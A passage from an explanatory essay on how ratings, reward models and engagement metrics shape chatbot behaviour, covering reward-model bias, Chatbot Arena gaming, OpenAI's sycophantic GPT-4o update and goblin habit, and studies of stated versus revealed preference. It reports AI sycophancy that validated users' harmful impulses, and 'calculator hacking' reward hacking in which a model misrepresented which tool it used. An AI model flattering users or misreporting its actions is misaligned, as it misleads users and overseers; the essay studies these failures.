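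Reward models can turn such modest tastes into strong ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had people and models choose between versions. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, including jargon and vagueness, more of the feature went with slightly fewer human votes (correlation −0.12) but clearly higher scores from a strong reward model (+0.36). The human sample is small, with 100 pairs per feature and three judges for each.

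For agreement, by contrast, the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. But general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, versus about 50% for people. So human raters may not be the main cause of a chatbot's flattery when its developer uses language models for some of the judging.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade more than 40,000 comparisons for how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on the Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and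 it was often largest where the user was right.

The exceptions are important, though. When users made invalid moral or personal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that datasets might differ because people who rate answers to their own prompts share the mistake, and so may favour agreement more. This fits the Arena, but Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations, so it can't be the whole explanation. Those raters may also have cared less about being right because they were paid to start the conversations.

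The audit weakens the claim that people just like flattery, but the data could still teach a chatbot to agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could be trained on many examples of justified agreement and learn that agreement is good in general. The chatbot might then agree with the gardener even when the gardener is wrong. The audit graded votes but did not train a chatbot on them, so it can't show how often this happens.

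In a separate experiment, the same researchers replaced human raters with a language model. They had Claude Opus write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

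The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of instructions for 1,000 steps. When the instructions favoured one of the 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers on average, compared with 36.9% when they favoured the opposite value. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 percentage points. The researchers had searched for 20 values likely to cause trouble, and another 20 picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a manager could approve "be supportive" and never see that another model had turned it into "don't contradict people".

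### When nobody asks for an opinion

A company can use its users' behaviour instead of raters. It might count thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did in 2025, or record how long people keep talking and whether they return. This is much cheaper than paying raters, and it measures what people do with a real product. But a user who sees only one answer can't compare it with another, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that they would have preferred it to an answer that corrected them. A long conversation may mean that the chatbot was interesting or that it kept getting things wrong.

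Even explicit praise can mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts that drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than others. Many of those the researchers read were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, in which users praised the chatbot to encourage it to do something harmful.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, openly aimed to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on records of the app's conversations. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and in another, if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. The chatbot then generated four drafts of each reply, and Chai used the reward model to pick the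 highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N selection.

The company ran A/B tests comparing the chatbot with and without a reward model. The table shows one test, which lasted 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

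Later versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the results depended on the choice of label. Selecting for continued conversation made chats much longer, while selecting for replies that people didn't reject brought twice the gain in users who stayed. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, also found that people with the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat "engagement" as one thing.

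Star ratings were less useful to Chai. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84% of the time, so it did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, give or take 2.5). One that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding perfect ones.

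On the four-grade scale, Chai intended its chatbot to be engaging. The company had a plausible case, since its users came for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues report how long people talked and whether they came back, but not how the winning replies differed from the losing ones. The reward model may have selected replies with better jokes, more cliffhangers or more flattery, and the method could work without anyone knowing which.

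The same label would be much worse for the gardener. A clear correction may end the conversation because the gardener has what they need and goes outside, and Chai's rule would count that answer as a failure.

### Competing for the same voters

Developers also compete for votes in public. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn its users' votes into a ranking that journalists, investors and customers can read. The ranking gives even a company that never trains on Arena votes a reason to release the version Arena voters like best, so those voters' taste for lists and informality can spread to many companies' products.

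In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 model with a high Arena score. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the launch. The Arena let a few companies do this and publish only their best result.

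Picking the highest-scoring of 27 versions gives an inflated score even if the versions are equally good. If each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions do differ, picking the winner also selects for whatever manners the voters liked. This is best-of-N selection again, but with whole models instead of single answers.

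Companies can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all of it, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but the test used the same kind of prompts as the training, so it can't show that the model got better at other tasks.

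Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained that the Arena showed its models too rarely. They disclose this, and they don't accuse the organisers of planning the result. They think some of the problems may have built up gradually, through a series of design choices and concessions to large companies, so the leaderboard itself may be a case of drift.

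The organisers published a policy on equal treatment in December 2024, after Cohere's first enquiries, though Singh and colleagues say that disparities continued. After the Llama 4 episode, the organisers said they would update their rules for submissions. They also offer scores adjusted for length and formatting, which should reduce the reward for adding a list but don't adjust for agreement or refusals. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes that favoured unsafe answers over refusals, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Llama 4 Maverick, a publicly released model, dropped five places.

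### How this differs from a feed

Like Facebook's feed, a chatbot trained on ratings depends on predictions of how people will react. Polish politicians adapted to the feed by posting more attacks, just as AI companies adapt to the Arena by tuning their models for it.

But a feed ranks posts that already exist and recalculates their scores each time. When Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, the next ranking could use the new number. A chatbot's reward model is usually used only during training. Its effects stay in the chatbot's parameters, mixed with everything else the chatbot has learned, with no separate weight for agreement that the company could set to zero. The company can retrain the model or instruct it to be less agreeable, but it then has to test whether that worked and what else changed. Chai's system was closer to a feed, because its reward model still chose among finished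 replies and the company could have switched it off.

A feed can also learn each user's tastes separately, while millions of people usually share one chatbot model. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists. A feed could give those people more paragraphs, but a single model trained on everyone's votes will tend to give them lists because they were outvoted.

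Even so, a shared model responds differently to different users. Many chatbots now receive a profile of the user along with the question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile that matched the person asking, inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these aren't rates for real users. But a company that tests its chatbot only on questions without profiles may miss how readily it agrees with customers whose profiles it receives.

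## What happened with OpenAI's flattering update and its goblins?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it four days later. In April 2026 it explained why its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. In both cases, a reward that OpenAI had chosen for another purpose helped to produce the trait. OpenAI has described both investigations in more detail than companies usually give. Its wish to protect its reputation may have shaped those accounts, but reporters have also interviewed its staff about the flattering update, so OpenAI's own account isn't the only source on that case.

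### Changes that looked good separately

The update was to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year to early May 2025. Engineers often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself.

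The change to feedback added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers, and the existing rewards score a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a plain one. Under the covariance result, with β at 1, training cuts flattery to 13%. Now suppose each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.3 in favour of flattery. Any one alone leaves the gap at −0.2, so flattery still falls, but only to 17%. All three together make the gap +0.4, and flattery rises to 27%. An engineer who tested one change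 at a time would see flattery fall in every test. Comparing that 17% with the 13% reached without the change would reveal the effect, but only if someone was measuring flattery.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its detailed account, gave a simpler explanation. The company had been trying to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective" and had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

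OpenAI's two posts don't make clear how new the use of thumbs-up data was. The shorter post describes it as a normal part of how the company trains its models, while the longer one describes it as an additional signal introduced in this update. Perhaps OpenAI had used the data before, but differently or with less weight. Staff who later examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked, which would fit either account.

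ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation, may have contributed too. The software developer Willison (2025) published a comparison of the prompts from before and after OpenAI's first repair. The launch prompt included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, said that the launch prompt had "unintended behavior effects". Someone wrote that instruction, so OpenAI presumably wanted ChatGPT to adapt to people, but adapting to a person's tone doesn't have to mean praising their ideas. The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI still withdrew the model after changing the prompt.

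### What the testers noticed

OpenAI's offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model without involving real users, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how engineers made many candidates, picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

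HH also had to go through a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised people in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The team had no score to back up its impression. OpenAI's specification explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not test for it before launches. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned people who deliberately use a model to do harm, rather than users who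 ask for an opinion on a business plan.

OpenAI says it could either launch a model that had done well in its tests or hold it back only because some testers had doubts. It launched the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was giving the test results more weight than the vibe checks.

This A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and judges its A/B tests partly by them, so a model that had learned to win approval with flattery could do well on both. The people in Model Behavior were judging whether HH treated users as the specification required, which the clicks didn't measure. OpenAI still had some reason to trust the test results, since testers can be wrong, and a company that always lets a few people's taste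 overrule its users will block some good updates.

### Release, rollback and the version that came back

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about unearned praise. Someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI.

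Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback of the update, which took about a day.

The model pleased its test users but then annoyed many people. Those who complained loudly may not have been typical of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Praise that is pleasant in one answer may also become tiresome by the twentieth, which is roughly what OpenAI meant when it said it hadn't properly considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

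The rollback did not remove the flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. It therefore made GG the default again knowing that it flattered people. On the four-grade scale, the remaining flattery was accepted, although OpenAI was working on fixes and presumably hoped to tolerate it only briefly. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5, a less validating default model.

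OpenAI had signs of trouble before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was helping them solve mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the messages "got it on our radar". The emails described what was happening to users and didn't identify flattery as such, but they gave the company's leaders a reason to ask how the model was treating users. GG came out only in late March, so some of the emails may have concerned an earlier version.

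The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued. No one can tell from these cases how much the flattery in any one version contributed, because people already in crisis may seek out long conversations.

### Return visits and the missing flag

OpenAI and the Times give much the same order of events, but OpenAI doesn't mention that people came back more often. It says users in the A/B test "liked" the model, and it lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure. Yet by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because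 OpenAI had previously cared more about whether its demonstrations impressed people.

OpenAI is open about its interest in return visits. Hannah Wong, its spokesperson, told the reporters that return visits show "ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a fair reason to count them, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. OpenAI says it misjudged what users wanted. Its employees also described a commercial reason for choosing HH over the other candidates.

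It is still unclear how much that reason mattered. The four employees described a test result, which doesn't show why the person who approved the launch did so. Neither account describes OpenAI training the model directly on return visits. The thumbs-up reward could have made many of the candidates more flattering, and choosing the one that brought people back most often could then have selected for flattery again. This would be the same kind of selection as trying many versions on Chatbot Arena and releasing the winner.

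The accounts also disagree about what the testers reported. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees remember a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

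But the difference affects how far OpenAI can be said to have chosen the flattery in HH. If the people who approved the launch heard only that the model "felt" slightly off, nobody had given them a specific trait to accept or refuse. If they knew what was in the Slack channel, they accepted the flattery. The best-supported grade for now is "warned of", because staff had named the problem but no public record shows that anyone with the power to stop the launch made a decision about flattery itself. A launch memo or a few messages from that week could change the grade.

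### Did someone ask for flattery?

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave a different explanation on X. His team had planned to let people see and edit the profile that the chatbot's memory feature built of them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive", he wrote, and objected to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies". Parakhin argued with his team about this until they showed him his own profile, which upset him too. The team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he added, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*.

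If this is how ChatGPT became flattering, part of the trait was intended, because decision-makers had seen how users reacted to frankness and had trained the model to be less frank. Parakhin also said that the flattery remains when a user turns memory off, because the training has changed the model itself, and that keeping a separate, franker model would be too expensive.

However, Parakhin worked for Microsoft, not OpenAI. The Decoder applies his remarks to ChatGPT, whereas Willison introduces part of the same quotation as "talking about Bing", Microsoft's search engine, whose chatbot is based on OpenAI's technology. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, goes further and infers that OpenAI told the people who rate its answers to favour sycophancy, but Parakhin's remarks don't establish that.

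So his story is decent evidence that a team at Microsoft made a chatbot more flattering on purpose, but weak evidence about OpenAI. It also wouldn't explain why the April version was so much worse than the one before. At most, ChatGPT might already have had some deliberate flattery, which the April changes increased.

### How the goblins multiplied

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff looked for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to check for those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

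The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and staff investigated again. Users could choose among several personalities for ChatGPT, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for Nerdy described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". They partly explained the whimsy, but mentions of goblins had also been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in the training was encouraging them. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare a model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these creatures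 higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is an example of the covariance result in a commercial product. However, the 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how many points a goblin added to a score.

OpenAI thinks that the habit then fed on itself:

1. Training rewarded the model for a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers happened to contain a creature. A bug in a program might become a "little goblin".
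3. Because those answers scored well, the model wrote more like them as training continued.
4. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learned to imitate the examples, creatures included, so the next batch of answers was likely to contain even more of them.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that goblins also became more common in answers without them. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both groups, though from a much lower starting point without the instructions. Reusing the answers as training examples gave the habit another way to spread, since people who collect good answers have little reason to reject one for a charming metaphor.

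In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

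OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. It was too late to keep the goblins out of the training, so the company gave the model an instruction that began, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The instruction made an exception for creatures that were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that users discovered the instruction before OpenAI had explained anything. OpenAI's explanation, published on 29 April, included a command for removing the instruction, for anyone who liked the goblins.

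### Why a habit leaves the personality that learned it

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the spread of goblins in small models. The researchers fine-tuned models to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then counted goblins under others. When the training prompt was the bland "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt described a character called Playful Mentor, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others.

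Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by the model's default persona, which is how it behaves without special instructions. They propose that all of a model's characters share something with this default, so training under a prompt close to it changes the shared part and spreads the new habit everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt mainly changes that prompt's character. To test this, they measured how much the model's internal activity under each prompt differed from its activity under the default before any fine-tuning. They then trained 120 models on four habits, including goblins and sycophancy. Habits stayed more confined to their training prompt when that prompt was farther from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for models based on Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for those based on Llama.

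By that reasoning, the goblins should have appeared only when the model was playing the playful, nerdy mentor. A model's earlier training may explain why they spread. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to say "goblin" without a system prompt, and then trained the same habit under a particular character, the average gap between that character and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled answers as training examples could have had a similar effect. The link is only plausible, because the researchers taught the habit with examples rather than a reward and used models far smaller than OpenAI's.

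They also found a way to confine most of the goblins to one prompt, by penalising the model during training for changing how it answered when it had no system prompt. In Llama, this cut goblins under the other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% without reducing them under the intended prompt. A company could use the same method to limit a quirk to one personality, but it would have to anticipate the problem before training.

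### Popular flattery, harmless goblins and hidden sums

OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing the flattering update but about four months to trace the goblins. The flattery appeared in a single update and was hard for users to miss. Mentions of goblins increased over several models, and any single mention looked like a harmless joke. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody noticed the trait until November 2025. Once the safety researcher had named it and staff had counted it, OpenAI had a warning but saw no need to act until the trait had become much more common. OpenAI intended the playful style, but the goblins came with it, much as errors came with warmth in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

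Once OpenAI knew about the goblins, they were easy to count and to decide against. A text search finds the word, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that usage depended on it. Flattery is harder to measure and to give up. A search for "great idea" doesn't show whether the idea was great, and a company that removes flattery may lose some of the approval and return visits that counted in HH's favor. Some users said they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

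GPT-5.1 also introduced a habit of sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Users had very little chance of spotting it, because someone who asks for 17% of a bill and gets the right answer has no reason to wonder which tool the model used.

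Users noticed the flattery at once, but to find this habit, someone had to examine what the model did with its tools. The habit grew even though OpenAI was already tracking it when it released GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. OpenAI's researchers had forecast 1.7 without looking at the real figure.

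## Do users want the traits that their feedback rewards?

Some users clearly want the traits their feedback rewards, but companies can't tell from clicks, return visits and thumbs-up ratings whether people value a trait or whether it exploits a weakness.

That leaves a strong objection to calling these traits a failure. Nobody forced anyone to argue under a Facebook post or to go back to a flattering chatbot, and in OpenAI's A/B test people preferred the flattering candidate's answers. A critic who says that millions of adults don't really want what they keep choosing may only be imposing a personal taste. The objection rests on what economists call revealed preference, the principle that what people choose is better evidence of what they want than what they say. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then watch quiz shows every evening, and it isn't obvious that the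 survey answer is the true one.

### The guest who finishes the chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would usually be right. Even a well-meaning host who goes only by how much people eat will refill both bowls. The platform in their model also aims only to make users happy, so greed can't explain what goes wrong.

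The model splits a person into an impulsive part and a reflective part. The person goes through a stream of posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, they move on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app.

Let v be the value of an item while the person is still interested, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the person is still interested with probability q. Each item appeals to the impulsive part with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average the person stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. They then watch another p/(1 − p) items on impulse and lose W on each. So

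session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and compare three video apps.

| | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos on impulse | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First app | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second app | 5/6 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Third app | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A company that records only session length sees the same 10 for all three, although users of the third would do just as well without it.

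The third app could have reached that point through A/B testing. Suppose its users always want five videos, and each redesign makes the next video a little harder to resist. As p rises from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.8, sessions grow from 5 videos to 6 and then 9, while the net value falls from 5 to 4 and then 1. Each redesign wins its test because sessions get longer. At p = 5/6 the net value reaches zero, and one more redesign makes it negative, so people quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the design with the most engagement always has zero net value for the user. When more moreish content is also more enjoyable, value can rise with engagement at first and fall only later.

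In this model, return visits are better evidence than long sessions because the reflective part of a person decides whether to come back. This supports OpenAI's interest in return visits. But a return shows only that the person expects the visit to be worth more than nothing, so it doesn't distinguish the first app from the second. The model also assumes that people forecast this correctly and that their reflective wishes are their real ones. Someone who spends an evening on an app against their reflective wishes, and is happy they did, might dispute the second assumption.

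### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of preference directly. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

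The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the feed in date order, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores usually vary).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
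| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The objection is partly right, since people liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall. Its tweets also made them a little happier, and angrier. But people said they wanted the political tweets it picked less than the political tweets shown in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so a team looking only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect this.

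Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person, from the ten tweets that person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but it also showed fewer tweets by the other political side. Almost all of the improvement came from that and from showing less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common.

The researchers avoided much of this with a small change to the ranking. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many tweets tied, and the researchers tried breaking the ties against hostile tweets. That greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. It also means that someone other than the user has decided hostility is bad, and that deliberate choice about a trait needs its own defence. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from,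 and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

A more recent audit suggests why people's behaviour differs from their stated wishes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans in autumn 2024 about values such as tradition and caring, then looked for the same values in the posts on their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less closely, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to object. Yet the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

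If that explanation is right, part of the problem is that when people object to a post, the feed shows them more like it. But Epstein and colleagues didn't test the cause, and their data on likes and replies came from only 149 people. When they repeated the study, they found the mismatch between people's values and the promoted posts among Democrats but not Republicans.

### Advice that people rate highly

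*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that ratings of a chatbot's advice are a better guide to what users want than replies to posts are. One might expect ratings to be better because someone who rates advice has at least stopped to judge it, while replying to an infuriating post takes a second.

They first compared 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. That figure is best read as percentage points, since on general requests for advice people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models scored 48 points higher. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The test included only posts where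 the verdict was yes, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one post described by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

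The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
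|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Half of the participants who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Even so, participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the same source. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

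Nobody heard the other side of the disputes in the live chats, so some participants may have been right and had nothing to apologise for. The chatbot used for comparison disapproved of what they had done. The study had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being told off, particularly when people don't deserve it. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the advice, not whether anyone made up with a friend.

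The result is still a problem for the objection, because the participants were unlike the party guest, who half knows that the chips are a mistake. As far as they could tell, they had nothing to regret, because the advice that misled them also convinced them that it was good. Asking people what they want on reflection helped identify the unwanted tweets, but these participants would probably have endorsed the flattery if asked the same question.

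A rating given minutes later would also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked at longer use. The researchers used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more tended to have worse outcomes.

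This doesn't prove that heavy use made anyone worse off. The researchers assigned people at random to different versions of the experiment, but the participants largely decided how long to talk. Someone who was already becoming lonelier might talk to ChatGPT more, and a bereavement could increase both the loneliness and the talking. Some heavy users may even have felt worse without the conversations. The link also doesn't show whether flattery played any role.

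### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users demanded the old model back during an online question session with Sam Altman. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. One Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reads, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

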